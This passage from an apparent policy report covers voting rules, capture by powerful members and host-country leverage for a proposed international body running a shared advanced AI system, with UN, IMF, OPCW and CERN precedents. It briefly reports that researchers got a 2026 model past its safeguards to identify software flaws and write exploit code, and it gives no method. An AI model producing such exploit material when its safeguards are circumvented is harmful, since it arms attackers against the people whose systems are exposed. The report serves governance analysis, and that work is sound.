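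The permanent agreement of 1973 was much stricter. Its text, published by the United Nations, enforced the 40% cap by dividing any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their votes. The United States could therefore no longer pass a decision alone, and on a board of about twenty it needed three allies to be sure of blocking one.

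Intelsat's interim committee took most decisions unanimously, so it rarely tested its voting rules in a serious dispute. Even its disagreements over satellite contracts were less serious than a dispute over whether to ask the AI about another member's defences would be. The voting thresholds could still have influenced unanimous decisions, since negotiators who know they can be outvoted will usually settle for less.

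### The arithmetic of a 52% share

Forethought's January 2026 draft for an international AGI project would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. It would reserve 10% for countries "in good standing", which have given up frontier training. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes.

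Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would win all of them, and everyone else would have a Banzhaf index of zero. Forethought accepts this openly, because it thinks the United States would not join otherwise.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote. If governments bought all of the 23%, the United States would need another 14.7 points to pass one. The eight founders together have 15, so almost any of them could block a proposal if no one else voted with the United States. But the United States could get the votes from a buyer instead. China, which the draft encourages to join, could in principle buy 15 points and pass a major decision with the United States against the votes of every other founder.

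Suppose that companies buy the whole 23%. Only 77 points then carry votes, and the United States has 52 of them, or 67.5%. If the project counts only voting shares, the United States passes the two-thirds test alone. It would also pass alone on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold shares didn't count. The draft is unclear about whether countries in good standing would vote with their free shares. If they did not, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%.

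Forethought's note gives two different rules for major decisions. The draft treaty text in its appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share. Under that rule, if non-voting shares are left out, the United States could decide alone when to release the model weights. It could also amend the treaty alone, since amendments are on the same list of major decisions. The note's summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of nine. The United States would then have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four of those could stop it.

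The discrepancy is probably an oversight, but it shows how easily a real charter could lose its main safeguard between the summary that ministers read and the text they sign. Fixing the denominator would help only a little, and the separate count of founders matters much more. If governments bought slightly more than one of the 23 points, the United States would drop below two thirds, but it would then need only one small ally.

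Selling votes at all can also favor richer countries. Druschke and Nievas (2026) found that where votes have a fixed price, these countries accumulate more power because the votes cost them less relative to the size of their economies. At the IMF, voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much by that measure.

### Comparing rules for the example body

The table applies several rules to the example body, assuming that the eight other members split the remaining 48% equally (6% each). The last column gives Banzhaf indices.

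| Rule | Other members the host needs to pass a decision | Other members needed to stop the host | Can the host block alone? | Host's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | 0 | Impossible | Yes | 100% |
| Two thirds of votes | 3 | 6 | Yes | 57% |
| 85% of votes | 6 | 3 | Yes | 18% |
| Two thirds of votes and two thirds of members | 5 | 4 | Yes | 25% |
| Intelsat's 1973 rule, with a 40% cap | 4 | 5 | No | 22% |
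| One state, one vote, simple majority | 4 | 5 | No | 11% |

If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the host needs only three partners and can choose the three that are easiest to win over. Also requiring a minimum number of members to agree is a much better protection, because it raises the number of partners needed to five without making decisions as difficult as an 85% rule would.

The host can block a decision alone under every weighted rule except Intelsat's, whose "all but three" clause lets six of the other eight members overrule it. That clause was written for about twenty governors, and with only nine members it amounts to a two-thirds requirement. Drafters who want a body that can act against its most powerful member need a clause like this. The table's other weighted rules can at best stop that member from acting alone.

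### Matching the rule to the decision

Forethought's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing weights and amending the treaty. It doesn't mention individual questions, and decisions not on the list need only a simple majority. A charter that copied the list would therefore let the host decide alone what everyone else may ask.

*Admitting a question.* The example body has 1,000 question slots a year, or about four each working day, so its board cannot debate every request. Reviewers could approve questions under agreed rules and let members object. Suppose that each of the nine members objects to 5% of questions, independently of the others. If one objection were enough to stop a question, only 63% (0.95⁹) would go through. If it took four, fewer than one question a year would be stopped on average. Real objections are not independent, though, and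 the four-member rule could leave a member unable to stop a question that threatens it alone. As a compromise, each member could send up to ten questions a year to the full board, where six of the nine members would have to approve them. The board would then vote on at most 90 questions a year, and the host would have one vote on each, like every other member.

*Releasing an answer.* A failed vote to release an answer favors any members who have already read it, so a veto would be especially valuable to a host whose officials run the system. The board could reduce this problem by voting on the terms of release when it admits the question, before anyone knows whom the answer will help. Six of nine members would again be a reasonable threshold. Some answers will turn out to be more dangerous than anyone expected, so a smaller group, perhaps three members, should be able to delay a release for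 a short fixed period. Extending the delay should require a new majority vote of the board, so that the smaller group cannot block the release indefinitely.

Releasing the weights justifies a unanimity requirement, because nobody can undo it and waiting usually does little harm. Intelsat's falling threshold would be a serious mistake for this decision, because a member that wanted the weights would only have to wait 60 days. Such a threshold suits budgets and maintenance, where delay does more harm than a poor decision. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders would back up its voting rule, since nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. If that worked, a host that ignored a vote would still lack the key. But the system has to use its weights to answer questions, so the protection would be weaker while the machines were running.

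*Amending the charter.* An amendment should be at least as hard to pass as the strictest rule it could change. If releasing the weights took unanimity but amending the charter took two thirds, a coalition could amend the release rule first. ITER, an international fusion project that includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union, requires unanimity for amendments. But unanimity also lets a privileged member keep its privileges for ever. The charter could avoid this by including a formula that revises vote shares every few years without an amendment, or a date on which the host's special votes expire unless the others renew them. Forethought's draft includes a promise of permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A promise to negotiate is weaker than an expiry date, and five years could be a very long time to leave one member with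 52% of the votes.

### Will the strongest member accept it?

A rule that binds the most powerful state may keep that state from joining. Forethought's overview suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, failed to bring in the United States partly because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. The evidence for this is weak, because the United States had other objections to the treaty and negotiators had offered it a guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council. In a similar case, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have removed its veto over punishments for breaking the plan's rules on atomic energy.

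Weaker states also have to be persuaded. When the IMF was founded, Western powers claimed the larger voting weights and offered the others an easy way to leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes an adviser to the US State Department who thought the threat of departure would act "as a brake" on the powerful. The threat works only if powerful members lose something when another member leaves. A host that had already received its allies' money, chips and researchers might lose little if they left.

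A dominant state is most likely to accept a bargain that gives it a veto over the most serious decisions but no power to take them alone. The United States accepted these terms at Intelsat in 1964. The main disadvantage is that the dominant state could paralyse the body. This matters more if it could run an equally good system of its own, because deadlock would then do it little harm and it could demand concessions in return for its consent. It matters less if the state depends on the other members for chips or data centres, because deadlock would hurt it too.

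The other founders therefore have their best chance of getting strict rules before they hand over anything the host needs. The European governments strengthened their position over Intelsat by negotiating with the United States as a bloc. Forethought likewise recommends that a small group of democracies agree on terms for AGI among themselves before approaching Washington. They could concede the headline figure of 52%, which an American president could present as control, and insist on the second count of members.

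## Checking for control by powerful members outside the vote

If a charter requires six of nine members to approve a decision, the host must find five partners, but the voting rule doesn't limit how it finds them. It could offer a partner a trade deal, fill the posts that prepare decisions with its own citizens, or threaten to stop funding the body. A body that serves one member's interests against its charter has been captured, even if every vote followed the rules. Political scientists have looked for capture at the UN, the IMF and the World Bank. None of those bodies holds anything like an oracle, but an oracle body would also depend on money, staff and goodwill, so a powerful member could influence it in the same ways.

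### Aid for members of the Security Council

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council go to countries elected for two-year terms, and these countries can't serve two terms in a row. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to look for vote buying. They compared the US aid each developing country received on and off the Council from 1946 to 2001, allowing for regional trends and worldwide year-to-year changes. US aid rose by 59% on average while a country served. UN development aid, which they tracked from 1960, rose by 8%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

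The rotation is close to a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher determines who gets a treatment. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't arrange to serve during a crisis. Cameroon and Angola could not have known that their terms would cover the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third of years, members received essentially no extra US aid. In the busiest third, their US aid rose by nearly 170% and their UN aid by 53%.

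US aid to a country was at its usual level the year before its election to the Council, rose in the election year, stayed up during the term and then fell back. This timing helps to rule out other explanations. If serving on the Council had made the country's needs better known, aid should have stayed high after it left, and if its international standing had been improving anyway, aid should have risen before the election.

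The 170% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms and treated a year without aid as a year with one dollar of aid, so a country that went from nothing to $13,000 counted as a 13,000-fold increase. When they left out the years without aid, the rise in important years was only about 40%. (That may be too low, since a first grant is a plausible reward.)

Whatever the percentage, the sums were small for the donor. Kuziemko and Werker put the extra US aid at about $16 million for a typical developing country and $45 million in an important year. At the higher figure, aid to five partners would cost $225 million a year, very little compared with the $500 billion that Leicht estimated for a middle-power AI project. If the founders of an oracle body were rich countries that didn't need aid, a host could offer them chips, military protection or access to its market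 instead.

The United States also seems to have used UNICEF, the UN children's fund. In important years, UNICEF's aid to Council members rose by 63%, while none of the four other large UN agencies showed a clear increase. Every head of UNICEF from 1947 to the time of the study was American. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors earmark some UNICEF money for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing only its own contributions.

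### Loans for members of the Security Council

*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) found a similar pattern at the IMF, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries took part in IMF programmes in 34% of the years in which they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council and 28% of other years. Comparing each country only with itself reduced the gap from six percentage points to 4.2. There was also some evidence that Council members' loans came with fewer conditions. The loans were no larger, which may mean that the IMF kept to its rules on loan size. *Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same three authors, found that Council members also received more World Bank projects, but again not larger loans.

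Dreher and colleagues tested whether the IMF effect was stronger in years when the Council was in the news and found no significant difference, which doesn't fit with the earlier study. They suggest that the large shareholders want elected members to owe them favours before anything important comes up. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it would explain loans in quiet years as well as in crises.

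Dreher and colleagues argue that a powerful state pays for elected members' votes because it wants spare votes in case one fails, and because a large majority brings legitimacy. Each elected member has less than 0.2% of the Council's voting power by the Shapley-Shubik index, a relative of the Banzhaf index. A strong state may therefore pay for a small member's support even when a voting-power index shows that the member is almost powerless.

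There is also anecdotal evidence of states being punished for their votes. When Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990, the US Secretary of State sent Yemen's ambassador a note calling it "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States cut all $70 million of its aid to Yemen, which received no IMF programme for six years.

### What the rotation can't show

Election to the Council isn't random. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more aid are more likely to win seats. This matters less for the studies above, which concern aid recipients, but it shows that money also affects who gets onto the Council. Bashir and Lim (2013) studied an earlier claim that temporary members suffer politically and economically because they receive aid in exchange for votes. They found that members did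 worse even when their aid had not increased, so researchers can't attribute everything that happens to a member during its term to aid.

*Foreign aid funnel?* tested the earlier findings by shuffling the dates of countries' terms on the Council and checking how often these imaginary histories produced effects as large as those in the real history. This method has exposed many false positives in other fields, but here it largely confirmed the findings.

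There is good evidence that powerful states pay Council members, but much weaker evidence that the payments change votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and sponsors seldom put a resolution to a vote if they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote, despite reported American promises of "rich rewards" to members that supported it.

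China seems to direct its money at the chairs of regional organisations rather than at Council members. Chen (2025), in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, found no link between Council membership and Chinese development finance, although earlier studies disagree with each other. But when a country chaired the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Chinese government agencies committed seven times as much to its government as in other years. Both chairs rotate, so this is also close to a natural experiment. A chair helps decide what the organisation discusses. In 2012 Cambodia, as chair of ASEAN, blocked a joint statement that criticised Chinese behaviour in the South China Sea, and two months later China pledged it more than $500 million in loans and grants. In an oracle body, the person who decides which questions reach the board would be a similarly attractive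 target.

### Why strong states accept modest votes

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, offers a theory of why this happens and why weaker states put up with it. Stone argues that international organisations follow two sets of rules. Formal rules set out votes and procedures and govern ordinary business. Informal rules let the strongest state take temporary control when its core interests are at stake. In return, that state accepts fewer formal votes than its power would otherwise command. The other members tolerate the exceptions because they need the strong state to stay and mostly share its long-term aims. If the strong state intervenes too often, the organisation loses its legitimacy and becomes less useful to everyone, including that state.

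With about 17% of the votes, the United States could not run the IMF by outvoting people. Stone describes how it gets its way without a vote:

- The managing director proposes each loan, and the Executive Board, which represents the members, can't amend it. Whoever influences the proposal has largely decided the outcome.
- The board almost always agrees unanimously, so members rarely test whether they could have stopped something.
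- Most board members never see the instructions that staff take into negotiations or the reports they bring back. The American board member routinely interviews the heads of missions to Latin America before they leave and after they return.
- In large crises, such as those in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior US Treasury officials took part in the details of the negotiations.

Stone argues that rules keeping the board at a distance protect the staff from every member except the one with enough people and contacts to get around them. At the IMF, that member is the United States, which also has the IMF's offices in its capital.

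Stone tested the theory on the conditions attached to IMF loans in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted conditions into nineteen categories, such as limits on foreign debt, and counted how many the IMF was testing at each review. He found no sign that the IMF imposed the most on the countries most desperate for money, as it would if staff wanted to expand their own power. Countries that mattered to the United States did get lighter conditions, but only when they badly needed the loan, as expected if the United States intervened to help its friends. Other borrowers dealt with staff who had broad authority and adjusted the terms to local circumstances.

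The evidence has gaps. Staff might also go easy on an important country for fear that its collapse would spread to others, and the data cover a decade in which the United States had no serious rival. But the theory explains how the same organisation can be impartial towards most of its members and still do what its strongest member wants in a crisis. A list of votes can't explain this, and someone who looked only at an average year would miss it.

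### Jobs, money and dismissals

Favours to other members are an indirect way to control a body. A powerful state can also work on the staff.

By custom, an American has always led the World Bank and a European the IMF, though neither charter requires it. Lower posts can matter as much. In the 1990s, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons relied heavily on experts lent and paid for by governments. In 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. The Security Council's replacement for the commission had to employ its inspectors as UN staff. An engineer on loan to an oracle body could spy on other members with less equipment, since their questions would reveal what they feared and planned.

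A large contributor can use its funding to change the voting rules. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American share of the UN budget from 25% to 20% unless the UN gave larger contributors more votes on budget matters. The General Assembly kept one vote for each state, but in 1986 it agreed that the committee that reviews the budget should decide by consensus. In practice this let a large contributor hold up the budget, which was most of what Congress had wanted. A member that paid half of an oracle body's running costs could make a similar threat whenever the charter came up for review.

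The clearest case of a powerful state removing a leader is the 2002 dismissal of José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites around the world. Its members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he go. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. A motion of no confidence failed in the executive council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all the members, who voted in April to remove him, with 48 in favour, 7 against and 43 abstaining.

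The charter provided for a vote and a court, but the vote was too easy to win and the court ruled too late to matter. The motion needed two thirds of those voting, and abstentions did not count, so 48 votes were enough in an organisation of about 145 states. A rule requiring two thirds of all members would have raised the threshold to 97. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

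### When international staff hold out

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, came under pressure over Iraq at almost the same time but did not give way. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The US government had relied on documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and he reported that these were not authentic. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. It then opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but found little support among the other members and dropped its objection in 2005.

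Timing is probably part of the reason ElBaradei kept his job and Bustani didn't. By 2005 searches of Iraq had shown that ElBaradei was right, and governments that had abstained in the vote on Bustani had seen what followed. ElBaradei's agency could also check claims for itself, since it had inspectors in Iraq and could examine the Niger documents without relying on the government that supplied them. If a member of an oracle body claimed that an answer was too dangerous to release, the body's staff would likewise need to be able to assess the danger without relying on that member's experts.

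The IAEA's independence did not prevent the war, because the United States could invade without the agency's approval. An oracle body's refusal to ask a question might constrain a state more, because the state could then get the answer only by using a comparable system of its own or seizing the shared one.

Researchers disagree about what makes staff independent. Stone thinks members who broadly agree on long-term aims, as rich countries do about financial stability, give staff wide authority. Lisa Martin, another political scientist, argues that staff gain freedom when the main shareholders disagree and can't give them clear instructions. Members of an oracle body would agree about medicine and disagree about defence. If Stone is right, they would give staff wide authority over medical questions and keep control of military ones. If Martin is right, staff could have the most freedom on the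 military questions.

Independent staff may also fail to follow the charter. In *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, Winter and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of World Bank loan conditions, whereas most earlier work had counted them. They found that the staff's own tendencies shaped the content more than interventions by powerful members did. This weakens the idea that the United States simply controls the World Bank. It also suggests that an audit that only counts decisions will miss some of the staff's power. For example, a reviewer in an oracle body who rewords a question before it reaches the system may change the answer more than a vote would.

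Two other studies examine where and when influence is strongest. In *Trading Favors?*, Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård (2022) tested whether governments on the Security Council could steer World Bank projects towards favoured regions at home. They found the effect mainly in the Bank's lending to middle-income countries, not in the arm that serves the poorest countries and follows stricter allocation rules. Erasmus Kersting and Christopher Kilby reported in 2021 that earlier evidence of American influence at the Bank came mostly from years in which the president's party did not control Congress. A president who can't get aid through Congress has more reason to look for it elsewhere. The first finding is more useful for a charter, because drafters can tighten allocation rules but can't choose who controls Congress.

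### A test for a charter

Someone judging a charter can ask what would stop the strongest member from using each of these channels. The safeguards below are proposals drawn from the cases above, and no oracle body has tried them.

| Channel | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Favours for votes | The host's aid, chip sales or trade terms improve for a member when it joins a reviewing panel | Draw reviewers by lot for each question; publish deals between members |
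| Control of the agenda | One official decides what reaches the board, and the board can't amend it | Let any three members put a request on the agenda |
| Private briefings | One member's officials meet reviewers before the board has the papers | Send all members the same papers at the same time; log every contact |
| Senior posts | One nationality keeps the same post | Bar consecutive holders from the same country |
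| Staff on loan | A government pays or promotes people who handle questions | Employ all such staff directly; restrict their return to government work |
| Earmarked or withheld money | One member could stop the body's work by paying late | Hold a reserve worth two years' costs; suspend the votes of late payers |
| Dismissal | Members can remove the head for "loss of confidence", and abstentions don't count | Appoint for one long term; require proven misconduct and two thirds of all members |

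The safeguards have drawbacks. If members can remove the head only for misconduct, an incompetent head may stay in office for years. Suspending the votes of a member that pays late could drive out the member the body most needs, so the reserve is probably the better protection. Reviewers drawn by lot will sometimes know little about the subject, which is a problem if the question is about viruses.

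Forethought's plan for a nine-member project does badly on one row because the leading companies it could hire are American. Many of the people who work most closely with the questions would probably be employed by firms under the host's law, and their careers would depend on those firms. A charter could reduce this risk by requiring the body's own staff to receive, review and submit the questions, while the company maintains the machines.

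An oracle body could also look for influence in its own records, and do it better than researchers can at the UN. Suppose that in one year the host submits 300 requests and the other members submit 700, and that reviewers accept 90% of the host's and 80% of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, but the host's requests might be better written. The body could test this by removing the requester's name from a random half of all requests. If the host's advantage disappeared when reviewers didn't know who was asking, its name was probably the cause. Nobody can run this experiment on the Security Council. Even with the names removed, though, reviewers could tell who had asked some of the questions.

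This kind of audit can detect routine favouritism, but it would miss a host that followed the rules on 995 questions and bent them on five, which is the pattern Stone's theory predicts. To find those five, an outside auditor would have to read the file on every decision that departed from normal procedure, including requests that members withdrew before any vote.

### Would a strong state always intervene?

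Stone's bargain depends on the strongest member's restraint, which an oracle would strain much more than a lending fund does. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone argues that a state with attractive alternatives can't commit itself to unfavourable rules when it cares intensely about the result. He also warns that an organisation's legitimacy is in danger if its strongest member becomes more tempted to intervene while losing power. His examples of the IMF's use in emergencies are five financial crises between 1994 and 2001. If only 2% of the example body's 1,000 questions a year touched the host's core interests, the host would be tempted to intervene 20 times a year.

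Simple arithmetic shows a second problem. Suppose that breaking the rules once gains the host G, and that the other members' cooperation is worth B to it in each of the T years for which it will need them. Leaving aside any discount for the future, the host does better to behave as long as

G < B × T.

If cooperation is worth 1 unit a year to the host for 20 years, a gain of 5 doesn't justify losing it. But if the answer would show the host how to build a better system of its own within two years, the host would lose only 2 units of cooperation, and the same gain would be worth it. This is breakout, in which a member uses what it gained inside a shared regime to build its own capability outside it. Some answers could free a host from needing its partners, whereas an IMF loan to a friendly government doesn't free the United States from needing the IMF.

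A strong state wouldn't necessarily interfere with every question. Most, such as how to stop a wheat disease, would give it no reason to. A host that already had a similar system could ask that one its secret questions, so it would have more interest in blocking other members' questions than in forcing through its own. It might also fear being caught. American influence at the IMF is hard to prove because it consists largely of conversations, but a question has to reach the machine, where a tamper-proof log open to all members would record it. The log would be of little use if the host could use its control of the territory to run the machine without it.

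One response is to give the strongest member a limited, public exception. The charter could let the host suspend a question for 30 days, up to five times a year, if it published a reason. The other members could then at least count how often the host used this power. The host might still use its informal influence as well. But if the host has no lawful way to stop a question it considers a threat, it will look for an unlawful one, and the other members may never learn that it did.

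The exception should not cover questions whose answers could end the host's need for partners, such as how to build a stronger AI. The host would value such an answer at least as much as any amount of goodwill, so the charter should not rely on goodwill for these questions. It should block them unless several other members actively help to submit them, for instance by each supplying part of a key.

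## Limiting the power of the host country

The host of an oracle body could stop it from working without winning a vote or influencing a voter. The machines would be on the host's territory and use power from its grid. Foreign officials and engineers would need its visas to reach them, and its export law might prevent the body from sending answers abroad. Even if a charter gave the host only one of nine votes, one of its officials might be able to cut off the other eight members with a letter. In June 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce did something similar to the users of two commercial AI models.

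### How the United States cut off foreign access in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected partners could use it, through Project Glasswing, to repair their own systems. About 50 organisations had access when the White House rejected a plan to add roughly 70 more, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns. They also thought Anthropic was short of computing power and feared that more users would limit the government's own access.

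By 1 June, the European Union was close to getting access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that day that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing, though the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. The next day President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing before release.

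On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The general public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from two of its models. The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could use them. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

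The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, that Anthropic had refused, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other theories, that the order was a response to Anthropic giving a South Korean telecoms company access without White House permission, and that it continued an older quarrel with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered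 most. The members of an oracle body would have the same difficulty if their host cited national security and kept the evidence secret.

Allies tried to regain access through negotiation. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported on 16 June that delegates at the G7 summit in France had discussed with Lutnick a scheme to exempt a few "trusted partners". One diplomat said these could be countries or companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that the leaders' meeting with the AI companies produced nothing conclusive.

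On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the partners were American.

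The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models and significant computing power for testing and research. The government therefore ended the dispute with firmer promises of access, while its allies were still waiting for Mythos 5.

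Foreign access has improved since July, but the US government still controls it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it thought this appropriate. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approved releases.

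Newman (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, that ENISA had received Mythos 5 that month. This was about 100 days after the first reports that ENISA would join Glasswing. Anthropic had already released an upgrade, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners on 1 September. In October the US government still had not published its framework for advanced models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

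### How far the case applies to a shared body

The dispute is good evidence of what a government can do to an operator under its own law. The first letter took effect within hours. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Even a court created by the charter would struggle to rule before an 18-day order ended.

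It is much weaker evidence about a treaty body. Anthropic was a private company with no immunity from US law, and no treaty entitled foreign governments to use its models. Breaking a treaty with eight allies would harm a host more than withdrawing a commercial product. The government's worry about attackers may also have been sincere. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

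In one respect, a shared body would be more exposed to its host government than Anthropic was. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the order also cut off American businesses, which gave them a reason to want it lifted. A shared body would know which member sent each question, so its host could exclude the other eight and keep using the system itself. A charter could let the host order an emergency shutdown only if the shutdown also stopped the host's own use, but this would do little to deter a host with a comparable system elsewhere.

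The legal argument over the June order also matters for an oracle. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Mayer Brown calls the department's new position novel. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. The government could respond that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of replies, a technique called distillation.

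The same essay discusses a theory from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that would affect an oracle body more. US export law covers information needed to develop controlled goods, such as certain weapons and advanced chips, so an individual answer might count as controlled technology even if access to the model did not. Few replies to ordinary customers would qualify, but members of an oracle body would ask difficult technical questions, and many of the best answers might. If the theory is right, the host's export office could decide which answers leave the country, regardless of how the members voted.

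### Headquarters agreements and visas

International organisations usually protect themselves with a headquarters agreement, a treaty that limits what the host country may do to their premises and staff. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States contains much of what an oracle body would need. American police can't enter the UN's headquarters without the Secretary-General's consent. In an electricity shortage, US authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies. A separate 1946 convention protects UN property from search and confiscation, and exempts the UN from restrictions on importing or exporting articles for official use. This exemption is the nearest existing defence against an order like the one in June, but its drafters had physical goods in mind and it might not cover an answer sent over a network.

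The record on visas shows how such promises hold up. The 1947 agreement forbids the United States to impede the travel of members' representatives to the UN, whatever its relations with their governments. When Congress approved the agreement, it added that nothing in it weakened the country's right to protect its own security. The UN has never accepted that this permits refusals, but US governments have refused visas anyway:

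- In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak.
- In 2014 it refused one to Hamid Aboutalebi, whom Iran had chosen as its ambassador to the UN. Iran eventually sent someone else.
- In August 2025 it denied or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials shortly before the General Assembly's annual meeting. The Assembly voted by 145 to 5 to let him speak by video.

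These cases are exceptions. Most delegates get in, including many from governments hostile to the United States. The host has broken the rule when it cared strongly about one person and expected little punishment. A reviewer from a rival state who could read an oracle's most sensitive answers would be an obvious person to keep out. Video solved the problem for Abbas, but it would not work for a reviewer who had to read secret papers in a secure room. It would be safer for the reviewing panel to meet in a different country from the machines, with a second secure site ready in case that country also refused someone entry.

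The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States has worked best when US courts enforced it. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the PLO's mission to the UN. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to accept arbitration, but the US government refused. A federal judge in New York then ruled that Congress had not clearly overridden the agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. Congress could still have passed a clearer law. An oracle body that relied on the general US statute on international organisations could also lose its protection, because the statute lets the president withdraw an organisation's immunities by executive order.

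A host's agreement with an oracle body should therefore include at least four promises that go beyond the UN's:

- Questions and answers that the body has approved are exempt from the host's export controls.
- Reviewers and engineers from every member receive long-term visas before the others send money or chips.
- Any emergency shutdown applies equally to the host's own use.
- The host's legislature enacts the agreement as domestic law, and the executive can't suspend it by order.

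### What CERN's border site does and doesn't protect

CERN began on the Swiss side of the border near Geneva and expanded into France under a 1965 agreement. An oracle body might copy this arrangement so that no single host controlled the whole site, though either host could still stop CERN's largest accelerator. The accelerator is a 27-kilometre ring that passes under both countries and can't run on only one side. CERN also gets most of its electricity from France, and it ended its accelerators' 2022 run two weeks early to save power during Europe's energy shortage.

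An oracle is easier to divide because it can be copied. With a complete system in each of two countries, members could use one if the other's host interfered, whereas a single system spread across a border would let either host stop it. However, a second complete system would also give thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

CERN also benefits from being based in Switzerland, which is not its most powerful member. The founders of an oracle body could likewise place the machines outside the strongest state. Forethought's proposed project would put half of its computing power in the United States, partly to make the project more attractive to American leaders and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there. If the US refused to join without a domestic site, the founders would have a serious problem, but they would also learn how much the US government valued physical control.

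### Splitting the machines, the switches and the key

Forethought's draft encrypts the divided weights so that two thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. It also places half of the computing power in founding countries other than the United States and gives every founder's leadership a switch that can shut down the data centres. Forethought proposes the encryption and the switches specifically in case the United States takes over the data centres after the project has built AGI.

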